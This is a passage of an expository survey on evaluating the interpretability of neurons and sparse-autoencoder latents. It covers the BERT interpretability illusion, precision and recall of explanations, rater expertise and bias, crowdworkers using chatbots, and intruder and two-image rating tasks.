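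After the team merged patterns with the same meaning, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from, which could have raised this number slightly, since someone who knows that a set comes from Quora may look for the kinds of questions people ask there. This knowledge is unlikely to explain neuron 221, where the three sets have nothing obvious in common.

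### Why the illusion occurs

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow and distinctive range of language. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's representation of the sentence with high accuracy. The top sentences from two corpora therefore lie in different regions of BERT's representation space.

The first reading of neuron 221 could still be right if the other corpora contained few questions about songs, because their top sentences would then be only the closest available matches. This explanation is probably right in some cases. When the team compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in two corpora, the ranges did not overlap in 62% of cases, meaning every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. The explanation fails in the remaining 38%, where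 the ranges overlapped, because unrelated sentences then activate the neuron about equally.

The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction, its top sentences, are therefore likely to be near each other and so resemble each other, even if the direction means nothing. The team compared how similar a direction's top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for the directions that annotators found meaningful (a score of 0.026) than for the others (0.010). This supports the explanation, though both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1.

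Unusual sentences were also overrepresented at the top of the rankings. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. These outliers do not fully explain the illusion, which persisted after the team removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

The third cause is annotator error. The six annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. They did not all judge the same sets, so differences in the sentences may explain part of the spread, but they are unlikely to explain a threefold difference on their own.

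BERT's neurons can still carry information. For 1.9% of neuron–word pairs involving common words, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased in all four corpora, which would almost never happen by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish these global directions from ones that track a concept only within a single corpus. They expect the top ten sentences to be a poor way to find global directions, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and the top ten may share one that is unrelated to the neuron.

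### How far the result extends

The evidence from BERT's earlier layers is thin. The team looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurred there too. A position in BERT's summary of a sentence is also less likely to be meaningful than an ordinary neuron, where the function σ acts on each neuron's input separately. The tie between neurons and random directions may therefore not hold for ordinary neurons or SAE latents.

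Neo and colleagues argue that their work may avoid the illusion. They reason that a neuron that promotes the word "only" should do so in any corpus, and they took their prompts from the Pile, which mixes code, books, academic papers and other sources. Each of their 50 sets of top prompts came from at least two of these sources. The argument is sensible, but they did not explain the same neuron separately using prompts from each source and compare the results. They also concede that a neuron might reach its highest activations in only one kind of text.

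Paulo and colleagues found that explanations scored about the same on average whether or not the examples came from the corpus used to train the SAE. This does not show whether a given latent would be interpreted the same way on a different corpus, because two explanations of one latent can differ in content and still score equally well. None of this work repeats the original experiment, in which people interpreted the same component on several corpora without knowing whether it was real.

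### Precision and recall

Even in a single corpus, top activating examples test only part of an explanation. If we treat the explanation as a way of predicting when the component is active, it can go wrong in two ways:

precision = P(component is active | explanation fits the text)

recall = P(explanation fits the text | component is active)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the terms in this direction, as do Huang and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for what is called recall here, and "sensitivity" for precision. Paulo and colleagues instead use "sensitivity" for how well an explanation picks out activating texts, which is recall. Because the names vary, checking each paper's formula is safer than relying on its terms.

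For an invented example, take a component that responds to races. It is most active on greyhound races and less active on horse races and motor races. All of the top 20 examples are about greyhounds, so a rater writes "dogs". In a corpus of 10,000 texts, the counts are as follows:

| | Component active | Component inactive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text mentions a dog | 50 | 450 | 500 |
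| Text does not mention a dog | 150 | 9,350 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

"Dogs" fits all of the top 20 examples. But only 50 of the 200 texts that activate the component are about dogs (25% recall), and only 50 of the 500 texts about dogs activate it (10% precision). An engineer who used the component to find texts about dogs would miss nine out of ten. The explanation still correctly predicts whether the component is active for 9,400 of the 10,000 texts (94% accuracy), because few texts activate the component and few are about dogs. Predicting that the component is never active would be right 98% of the time.

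Oikarinen and colleagues point out that asking raters whether an explanation fits the most activating inputs measures only recall. More exactly, it measures recall at the top of the activation range, which is why "dogs" gets 100% on the top examples but 25% overall. It doesn't measure precision, because raters see no texts on which the component is inactive. Broader explanations such as "animals" or "nouns" would therefore also get 100%.

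Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the metrics. They took neurons whose correct concept they knew and damaged that concept's labels. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of the labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added labels to random inputs until there were twice as many, as if the explanation were too broad. A useful metric should score the damaged labels at least 0.001 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages below are the shares of neurons where the metric did this, averaged over vision and language models.

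| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 score (harmonic mean of the two) | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, inputs drawn at random | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top inputs and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Recall never fell when the explanation became twice as broad. Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and two other measures that combine precision and recall. Passing is a low bar because the tests check only whether the score falls, not whether it falls enough to change anyone's mind.

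The last row of the table matters because mixing top examples with random ones is a common way to save effort. It looks as though it should test precision, but the random half rarely contains the texts that would expose a broad explanation. Huang and colleagues calculate this for an automated score that used five top examples and five random ones. If a share *p* of texts would reveal the error, the chance that five random texts include at least one of them is

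1 − (1 − p)⁵

which is about 5p when *p* is small. For "dogs", 4.5% of all texts mention a dog without activating the component, so the chance is about 21%. If *p* is 0.1%, it is about 0.5%.

This is how the neuron explanations that Huang and colleagues tested could have scores of at least 0.8 and yet an average F1 of only 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, was active on "1959" but not on "2003". Among these 300 neurons, the automated score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it was useless for picking the best of them. (All 300 had high automated scores, and the correlation might be better over the full range.)

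The precision of 0.64 used to calculate this F1 has its own bias. Huang and colleagues had a language model list words that fit each explanation and write sentences containing them, so a rare colour like "magenta" could count as much as "red". Precision in ordinary text could be higher or lower.

Texts written to fit an explanation are still an easy way to catch one that is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labeled "web development instructions" that did not activate on any of the texts written from that label. A better description named the programming language Dart. Another latent was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but was actually active on the word "Hates" in film titles. However, written texts cannot reveal an explanation that is too narrow. If a neuron activates for every day of the week but is labeled "Wednesday", texts written to fit the label will activate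 it, and the test will miss its response to the other days. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such texts alone.

### Looking beyond the top examples

One remedy is to show raters the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues had a language model explain more than 500 latents using different samples of examples. They then tested each explanation on 100 non-activating texts and 100 activating ones, with ten from each tenth of the activation range. Explanations written from top examples were short and precise, and better at ruling out non-activating texts, but they did worse on weaker activations and had a lower average score. Many studies test only on top examples, which would have hidden this problem.

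*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the top-activating examples are often near-copies of one another, which leads the explainer to describe the exact wording they share. The paper adds five randomly chosen activating passages to the top five.

Weaker activations can reveal a broader concept or just noise, and it can be hard to tell which. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a latent that activates most strongly on bombs and nuclear weapons, and more weakly on troops, an attack and a threat from Pakistan. These weaker examples suggest that "nuclear weapons" is too narrow a label. Another latent in the study activates weakly on "shuttle" in a text that is not about space and on "enterprise" where the Enterprise is an aircraft carrier. This looks more like a word match that the model has not fully suppressed.

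If weak activations are mostly noise, showing them to raters lowers the interpretability rating by an amount that depends on how the examples are sampled. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 texts. In 100 of them, its activation is 20 and the explanation always fits. In the other 900, its activation is 1 and the explanation fits 180 of them.

| How the researcher picks activating texts | Share that the explanation fits |
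| --- | --- |
| The 20 strongest | 100% |
| In proportion to activation | 75% |
| Half strong, half weak | 60% |
| At random | 28% |

Only the first row would satisfy the 80% rule that Elhage and colleagues used and later distrusted. Taking equal numbers from each quarter of the ranked activations, as *DECODE* (2026) does, gives the same 28% on average as random sampling, because each quarter contains the same number of texts. Dividing the activation range into equal intervals, as Bricken and colleagues did, gives strong activations much more weight.

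Which figure is right depends on how someone will use the latent. An engineer whose alarm triggers only above an activation of 10 can ignore the weak activations, so 28% would be far too pessimistic. It is the right figure for someone who treats any activation as a sign of the concept. To test whether the model itself uses the weak activations, a researcher could set only those to zero and see whether the model's predictions change. If the predictions stay the same, there is little reason to count the weak activations against the explanation.

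Raters also need different samples for writing an explanation and for testing it. When Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer examples from every tenth of the activation range, some explanations became too broad to be useful because the explainer had fit them to noise. Writing the explanation mainly from strong examples and testing it on new ones from the whole range avoids this. Scoring strong and weak activations separately shows where the explanation stops working.

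Researchers can also allow several explanations for one component. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues took 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a component's activations, sorted them into five groups by meaning and described each group. They found that one neuron, which earlier researchers had listed as possibly having a single meaning, responded to quantities, articles such as "a" and "an", and opinions.

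Their headline result compares the best of five descriptions of a neuron with the single description produced by an older method. They measured how often a text written to fit a description activated the neuron more than a random text did, where 50% is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best description scored 85%, compared with 64% for the older method. But the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt, and the average of the five was 65%, almost the same as the older method. The extra descriptions do help a reader see that a neuron has several meanings.

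### Other corpora and near misses

Drawing examples from several corpora is the obvious response to neuron 221, but it lowers the scores of specialised components. A corpus of novels contains no Dart code, so a Dart latent's top examples there will be whatever text activates it faintly, and a rater will reasonably see no pattern. Counting this as a contradiction would penalise the latent for being specific. If raters can see activation strengths on one scale for all corpora, they can tell a weak match from a second meaning. Neuron 221 would be a real problem if songs and battles activated it equally, but much less of one if battles barely activated it.

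Measuring precision requires texts on which the component is inactive, and random ones are usually too easy. In the example of the races, suppose a rater who has been told "dogs" must sort the top 20 examples from 20 random inactive texts. About one of the inactive texts will mention a dog, so the rater will get roughly 39 of 40 right, or 98%. If all 20 inactive texts are about dogs, such as advice on feeding puppies, the rater will call every one active and score 50%, no better than guessing. These texts are called near-miss negatives because they resemble the activating examples or fit the explanation but do not activate the component.

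A score from near misses does not estimate how well the explanation does on ordinary text, where feeding advice for puppies is rare. It can also be too harsh. When weak activations are noise, a borderline text's activation may land just above or just below zero, and a rater with the right explanation will be marked wrong about half the time on such texts. Near misses also expose feature absorption, a known fault of SAEs that Tian and colleagues describe. For example, a latent for mathematics may fail to activate on algebra because a narrower latent for algebra activates instead. "Mathematics" then has poor precision as an explanation of the first latent. This is a failure if someone plans to use that latent alone, but the dictionary as a whole may still represent mathematics well.

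## Who the raters are and what they know

One rater may see a pattern in 20 passages where another sees none, because they know different things. They may also have different reasons to hope for a Yes. Studies of language models have mostly used the paper's authors or their colleagues as raters, while studies of vision models have more often hired crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. A few studies have recruited experts in the subject the model deals with.

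### What raters can recognise

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a latent that is active on a token if the same token came just before "board" earlier in the text. After "blackboard", for example, it is active the next time "black" appears, and it makes the model more likely to predict "board". Other passages might have "chalk" or "card" highlighted, and a crowdworker would probably think the words were unrelated. An interpretability researcher knows that models often continue a sequence they have seen before, which is called induction, and would check what followed the word the first time. By the paper's rough estimate, latents of this kind make up 5% of the live latents in one SAE. Raters who had never heard of induction could therefore lower the result for that SAE by up to five percentage points.

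Crowdworkers are a better choice when the claim is that ordinary people can understand a component, as with pictures of everyday objects. Experts could inflate that result by recognising things that most people would not. But crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so they have a reason to finish quickly. If the form requires a written explanation only after a Yes, No is the faster answer, and the measured interpretability may be too low. Instructions to find a pattern encourage Yes answers instead.

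Subject experts can recognise patterns that crowdworkers and interpretability researchers would not know. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies a model that retrieves medical texts, five medical experts read descriptions of latents and predicted whether each latent would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. However, the latents came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the experts never saw the difficult ones. Measuring how much medical training helped would require giving the same passages to people without it.

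Expertise can also mislead a rater. One latent in the gene-reading model described earlier is active on the letters "OL" in GOLGA4, GOLGA8A and GOLPH3. All three genes code for proteins of the Golgi apparatus, a part of the cell, so a biologist might well accept "Golgi genes" as the explanation. A rater who knew no biology would see only the shared letters, and would be more likely to identify them as the correct explanation.

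Authors and their colleagues understand the technical displays best. Authors also have the most to gain from a high score. Colleagues have less to gain, but they often know what result the authors hope for and may share their belief in the method.

### Three studies with authors or colleagues as raters

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the Gated SAE, which calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. To test whether its latents were easier to interpret than those of a standard SAE, the team had five raters judge 150 latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B and seven raters judge 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters saw the latents in random order and did not know which type of SAE or which layer each latent came from. The paper calls the raters experts without naming them, and it thanks a colleague for help with labelling, so the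 raters were probably authors or people they knew.

Each rater judged equal numbers of latents from the two types of SAE at every layer and site (the place where the SAE reads the model's activations, such as the output of the attention heads). The team then compared the answers in pairs, so each rater's strictness affected both types equally. Without pairing, differences between raters can look like differences between methods. Suppose one rater says Yes to 80% of latents and another to 50%, regardless of the method. If the lenient rater judges 80% of the new method's latents and only 20% of the old method's, and the strict rater judges the rest, the new method scores 74% and the old one 56%. The raters in this study seem to have applied somewhat different standards, though the statistical evidence is weak.

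The overall advantage of 0.13 mentioned earlier, on a scale from 0 for No to 2 for Yes, varied a lot by site:

| Site | Mean advantage of Gated SAEs | 90% confidence interval | One-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sites | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Output of the neuron layer | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Output of the attention heads | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Running total passed between layers | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

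The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if Gated SAEs were no better. Overall, the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a modest one, and the team concluded only that the two types are at least comparable. Nearly all of the difference comes from the neuron layer. Checking three sites raises the chance of a lucky result, but a p-value of 0.003 is small enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. A study that had rated only the neuron layer would have reported a clear advantage for Gated SAEs.

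Because of a debugging problem, the raters judged the latents from Gemma's attention heads separately, so they knew which site those latents came from. Going by the study's design, this affected 64 of the 192 latents. The raters still did not know the type of SAE. If they expected attention heads to be hard to interpret, they may have rated all 64 more harshly, but knowing the site gave them no reason to favour Gated SAEs.

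A follow-up study, *Jumping Ahead*, compared three types of SAE on the model Gemma 2 9B: Gated SAEs, TopK SAEs (which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents at each token) and the team's own JumpReLU SAEs (in which a latent must exceed a learned threshold to count as active). Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, 405 in total, again in random order and without knowing the source. They rated the three types about equally interpretable. With 135 ratings per type, chance alone could produce a gap of about 12 percentage points between two types, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

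The attention-output study measured what share of latents was interpretable and did not compare its SAEs with a rival. Two authors inspected 30 randomly chosen live latents from each of 14 SAEs and reached a verdict together. For the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the share they rated interpretable ranged from 60% to 97%, with an average of 80%. Because the samples were small, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest-rated layer runs from 41% to 77%.

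The two authors decided together, so there is only one verdict per latent and no way to tell how often they would have disagreed on their own. One may also have persuaded the other. A second rater can point out examples that don't fit, but the pair could have recorded separate verdicts before discussing them.

The authors calculated the percentage of interpretable latents without counting dead ones, which activated less than once in 100,000 inputs. For one SAE, trained on a two-layer model, they rated 83% of live latents interpretable. They found 586 induction-like latents in that SAE's dictionary of 16,384. These make up 5% of the live latents, which implies that roughly 70% of the dictionary was live. The interpretable latents would then be about 60% of the whole dictionary.

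### Favouring a method

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what one already believes. Raters may believe that the new method is better before they see any examples, and after a few examples they may also form a guess about what the latent responds to. Either belief can bias how they judge the examples that follow.

Even a weak attachment to a side can make people favour it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students played expert witnesses and assessed an alleged victim's statement. Students hired by the prosecution were more likely to find the statement valid than those hired by the defence. An author who has spent a year developing a type of SAE presumably feels much more attached to it than these students did to their side.

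Hiding the source of each latent removes this bias, as long as raters can't work out the source for themselves. The raters in the study of Softmax Linear Units were also blinded, but those units suppress small activations, which an expert might notice. Standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, according to the paper on Gated SAEs, so showing activation strengths could also reveal the source. Researchers can test the blinding with little extra work by asking raters to guess each latent's source after rating it. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

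Blinding protects the comparison between two methods better than it protects either method's score. A rater who believes that SAE latents generally make sense may rate both types of SAE generously, which makes both percentages too high but leaves the difference between them roughly right. The attention-output study had only one type of SAE, so hiding its name would have achieved nothing. The researchers instead set themselves a high bar, which may have offset their hope of finding interpretable latents or even overcorrected for it.

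### Holding on to an early guess

Hiding which SAE a latent came from does not prevent a rater's first guess from influencing how they read later passages. Suppose the first two passages for latent 812, the one that seemed to respond to cooking measurements, come from recipes, and the rater guesses that the latent responds to recipes. A later passage, where the activation is weaker, gives the proportions of sand and cement in a mortar mix. Someone who read that passage first might have thought of ratios or building work, but a rater already thinking of recipes may decide that it is close enough, or that the weak highlight is noise.

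An early guess can also lower a score. If the first three passages happen to be about cakes, a rater may settle on "baking", find that the next ten don't fit, and tick No without looking for a broader pattern.

Forgiving raters can also distort comparisons between methods. If one dictionary has more stray activations than another, these raters have more misfits to explain away, so they help that dictionary more. This can make a real difference between two SAEs look smaller, even when the blinding is perfect.

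Psychologists and forensic scientists have studied how the order of evidence affects judgment. Otgaar and colleagues summarise an experiment in which students read several reports and gave higher estimates of the chance of a military attack when a confirming report from an expert came first. In another experiment, mock jurors who gave a tentative verdict tended to stick to it at the end. That is weaker evidence, because jurors who read the evidence the same way both times would also give the same verdict.

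Knowing about a case can bias trained experts too. Handwriting experts who know that a suspect has confessed are more likely to attribute a signature to that suspect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes fingerprint examiners who often withdrew their own earlier matches after learning of a mistaken match in a previous case. It also cites a review that found effects of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

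Forensic laboratories have responded by controlling the order in which examiners see information. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official investigation pointed to circular reasoning, and the FBI's laboratory moved towards having examiners study the evidence before the suspect's print. In the general method, called linear sequential unmasking, examiners start with the material that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them.

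These findings make it likely that early guesses affect raters of latents, but they don't show by how much. A confession is irrelevant to whether two signatures match, whereas the top activating examples are evidence about a latent, so a rater can reasonably use them to interpret weaker ones. The laboratory tasks also involved a single serious decision, while a rater makes dozens of quick ones with no consequences. On the other hand, the face recognition study names ambiguity as one of the main factors in whether bias affects a decision, and weakly activating examples are often very ambiguous. A simple, direct test would be to show two groups of raters the same examples, strongest first for one group and in random order for the other, and compare their explanations and ratings.

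Sequential unmasking is easiest to apply to information that comes from someone else. A rater who reads a language model's label before the passages is much like a handwriting expert who has heard that a suspect has confessed. It is better to show the passages first, have the rater write an explanation, and only then reveal the label or the latent's effect on the output.

The right order for the passages is less clear. Seeing strong examples first makes a pattern plain but can suggest one that is too narrow, while starting with a random mixture may leave the rater with no idea what the pattern is. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists a similar question about the order in which they would review the evidence in a case. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview before watching the recording, and sixteen would watch the recording first. Both groups would leave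 the suspect's statement until last. If experts can't agree on the least biasing order, the safest choice is to vary it between raters and see whether the ratings change.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

Researchers who hire crowdworkers avoid most of the problems caused by raters' loyalty to a method, but they can't be sure that a person did the work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran an online survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using one. They suspected 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 84% of the 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

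Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a larger study that found much less AI use. Andrew Gordon and colleagues collected about 4,800 responses through 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably machine-generated. On Mechanical Turk, they flagged about 16% of 400 responses. They were mainly looking for software that completes whole surveys, whereas Xu and Malkin also counted people who got help with a single answer, so the figures don't contradict each other. Prolific funded the larger study and built its detector. In a test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but outside researchers can't check it because Prolific hasn't released it.

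Researchers disagree about how much AI respondents threaten online surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed many kinds of quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings overstate the danger. (Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.) Westwood's result is little evidence of how often AI respondents complete real surveys. But cost is unlikely to deter people from using them for long. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had an AI agent complete a survey for about four US cents, while human participants received £0.75.

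Several popular checks for language model use work poorly. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 reported seeing some answers from language models, and nearly two thirds of the 44 treated unusually fast completion as a sign. But the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study tended to be slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for other participants. Rejecting very fast answers catches people who click at random but misses people who switch back and forth to a chatbot.

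When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Only 67% of suspected users answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. Some people probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

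Rilla and colleagues tested nine AI agents on a set of checks, running each agent 40 times. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably detected all nine. Written answers distinguished the agents from 3,242 human participants far better than timing, mouse and keyboard behaviour or self-ratings did.

This is a problem for rating studies in which people only tick boxes. A rater can show a chatbot a screenshot of the passages and click the answer it gives, which leaves no pasted text to detect and no written answer to read. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) used several safeguards in a similar task, in which participants labelled online posts in bundles of 30. The researchers banned AI, blocked known browser agents, flagged anyone who copied text, and excluded people who failed two of three attention checks in a bundle. But the checks told participants which label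 to choose, and a chatbot can follow such an instruction at least as well as a person. Asking for a short written explanation with every answer, including every No, would give researchers text to examine and remove the incentive to choose No to save time.

If crowdworkers answer with a chatbot, the study no longer shows whether people understand the latent. The answers may still be good, and on a latent for base64 text they would probably be better than the average crowdworker's. The suspected chatbot answers in Xu and Malkin's study were also more alike than the others. If three crowdworkers consult the same model, their matching answers look like three independent opinions but are closer to one.

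### The case for authors as raters

Authors who act as raters avoid most of these difficulties. They know what induction looks like, can read a display of output effects without training, and have a reason to spend five minutes on a difficult latent. Velutharambath and colleagues note that some researchers already prefer expert or author assessments to crowdsourcing. Authors' ratings also don't always favor their own work. The Gated and JumpReLU SAE teams both reported that their blinded raters gave the new designs no clear overall advantage.

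But those two results come from blinded comparisons, where hopes for the new method had little chance to affect the ratings. They don't justify trusting an author who rates a single dictionary and reports that 80% of it is interpretable. The author knows what number would look good and often decides what counts as a Yes. Preregistration (publishing the rules before rating begins) limits only some of that freedom. Authors have also looked at many latents from the same SAE while developing it, so they may recognise in seconds a pattern that another researcher would miss. Their ratings can therefore overstate how useful the dictionary would be to anyone else.

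I would trust blinded authors to compare two methods, especially with paired ratings like those in the Gated study. To estimate the share of latents that are interpretable, I would prefer raters from another research group, who have the same technical knowledge but nothing to gain from the answer. If having them rate every latent is impractical, they could rate a random subset of those the authors rated. If the authors accept 80% of that subset and the outside raters accept 60%, the headline figure depends heavily on who rates the latents.

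## Testing raters' predictions instead of asking for their opinion

If a rater who hopes that a latent is interpretable ticks Yes, nobody can show that the answer is wrong. Being generous is harder when the rater has to predict which of several new texts activates the latent, because researchers can check the prediction by running the model. They can also compare the rater's score with the known success rate of guessing. However, raters can find the right answer without understanding the component, and in some tasks the answer key is only an estimate.

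### Finding the intruder

Topic model researchers faced the same problem long before SAEs became popular. A topic model sorts the words in a large collection of documents into topics, and papers usually printed a few topics to show that they made sense. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) instead showed people the five most probable words of a topic and one intruder, in random order, and asked which word did not belong. The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so it would not stand out just by being rare. Most people can find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

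Eight paid workers took each test, for three types of topic model trained on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The type that was usually best at predicting the words in new documents did worst on the tests. Chang and colleagues suggest that the test may be partly responsible. That type of model finds topics that are related to each other, so the intruder may come from a topic very similar to the one shown. A poor choice of intruders can therefore lower a model's score even if its topics are good.

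A fairly clear topic can also get a low score. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. At most one worker was right, which is worse than guessing, but the topic makes good sense apart from that word.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the test to SAE latents. Each trial has five passages of 32 tokens. Four come from the same decile (tenth) of the latent's activations, so they activate it about equally strongly. The fifth, the intruder, activates a different latent but not this one. Highlights mark the activating tokens in the first four passages and random tokens in the intruder. Raters don't have to describe the pattern, so a latent can pass even if its meaning is hard to put into words.

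The authors took the test themselves on 56 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model, averaging 10 to 20 trials per latent. They found the intruder in 65% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing. In trials from the most active deciles, they found it 78% of the time. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

To see what 65% means, suppose that a rater either recognises the intruder or guesses. If the rater recognises it in a share *k* of trials, then

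accuracy = k + (1 − k)/5

and an accuracy of 65% implies that *k* is about 56%. In a test with only two options, the same rater would score 78%. Scores from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable until someone converts them.

A high score does not show that a latent has only one meaning. Suppose a latent is active equally often on chess notation and on Polish surnames, and the intruder resembles neither. In half of the trials, three of the four activating passages are of one kind and the fourth is of the other, so the rater has to guess whether the fourth passage or the odd passage from outside is the intruder. In the other half, the activating passages split evenly or are all of one kind, so the intruder is the only passage that resembles none of the others. A perfect rater would score 75% on this latent, which is higher than the average in Paulo and Belrose's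 study.

Using authors as raters is less of a problem here than in a study with ticks, because wanting a high score doesn't help them find the intruder. Authors may still do better than other people, since they know how the test works. The random highlights could also give away some intruders. If four passages have whole nouns highlighted and the fifth has "of" and half a word, the fifth is probably the intruder, whatever the latent means. Highlighting the tokens that activate the intruder's own latent would remove this clue.

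Raters can also learn during the test. Fifteen trials on one latent contain up to 60 activating passages, so by the end a rater may recognise a pattern that four passages would not have revealed. Paulo and Belrose made learning harder by choosing the latent for each trial at random, so that long runs of the same latent were rare, and by hiding the decile. But a rater may well remember some of the 56 latents. Comparing accuracy on the first and last few trials for each latent would show how much learning matters. Learning is not a problem for the claim that people can understand a latent after studying it at length, but it would make the evidence that four examples are enough look stronger than it is.

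### Choosing between two images

Vision researchers have mostly used a task with two options. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the channels of Inception v1. A channel applies one small filter at every position in an image, and the team averaged the resulting activations to get one response per image. Participants saw nine reference images with very high activation and nine with very low activation, then chose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. The references were either photographs or synthetic images optimised for the channel. The new photographs also came from the two extremes of activation, because the team wanted to measure the best performance people could reach.

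The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references and in 82% with synthetic images. Without references they scored close to 50%, so the two new photographs alone did not reveal the answer. In a second experiment, 10 people who knew this type of network did no better than 13 who didn't, although groups this small might not reveal a modest difference. With only one strongly activating photograph as a reference, accuracy was 73%. It tended to rise when participants saw more references, or when they also saw images with low activation.

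Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five very easy ones that checked their attention. They received feedback after every trial. For each model and type of reference image, the team recruited until 63 people had passed its checks, so that 30 people judged each component. It collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 components and kept 76,000. The team meant to exclude repeat participants, since practice would have given them an advantage, but a technical fault let some through, and it discarded 10,570 responses for that reason alone.

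Bigger models and training sets did not make components easier to interpret. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine models, and none did better than GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1), which was almost ten years old. The team had planned the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so a smaller benefit of scale could have gone unnoticed.

The 80% also depends on using extreme photographs. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and kept the same references. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it dropped almost to chance. This test might be unfair if a component responds to one kind of image at the very top and to another slightly below. The team argued against this possibility because the activations formed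 one smooth distribution without separate peaks. But a smooth distribution can still contain unrelated kinds of inputs, such as the text about songs and battles that activated neuron 221 in BERT. If that happened here, the drop in accuracy is a sign that the top images explain only part of what the component does.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later solved the same trials with a simple rule. The rule uses a standard measure of how similar two images look to people, and picks the new photograph that looks more like the strongly activating references and less like the others. Its scores for individual components correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy, and the team estimated that noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. Participants may therefore have succeeded mostly by matching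 pictures that looked alike, which is enough to predict which of two extreme images activates a component without any idea of what the component detects. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants picked the right image.

### Right answers by elimination

Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study described a shortcut, which was to work out which photograph belonged with the low-activation references and choose the other one. Colin and colleagues give an example in which the low-activation references include corn, and so does one of the new photographs. A participant can then correctly choose the other photograph without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common.

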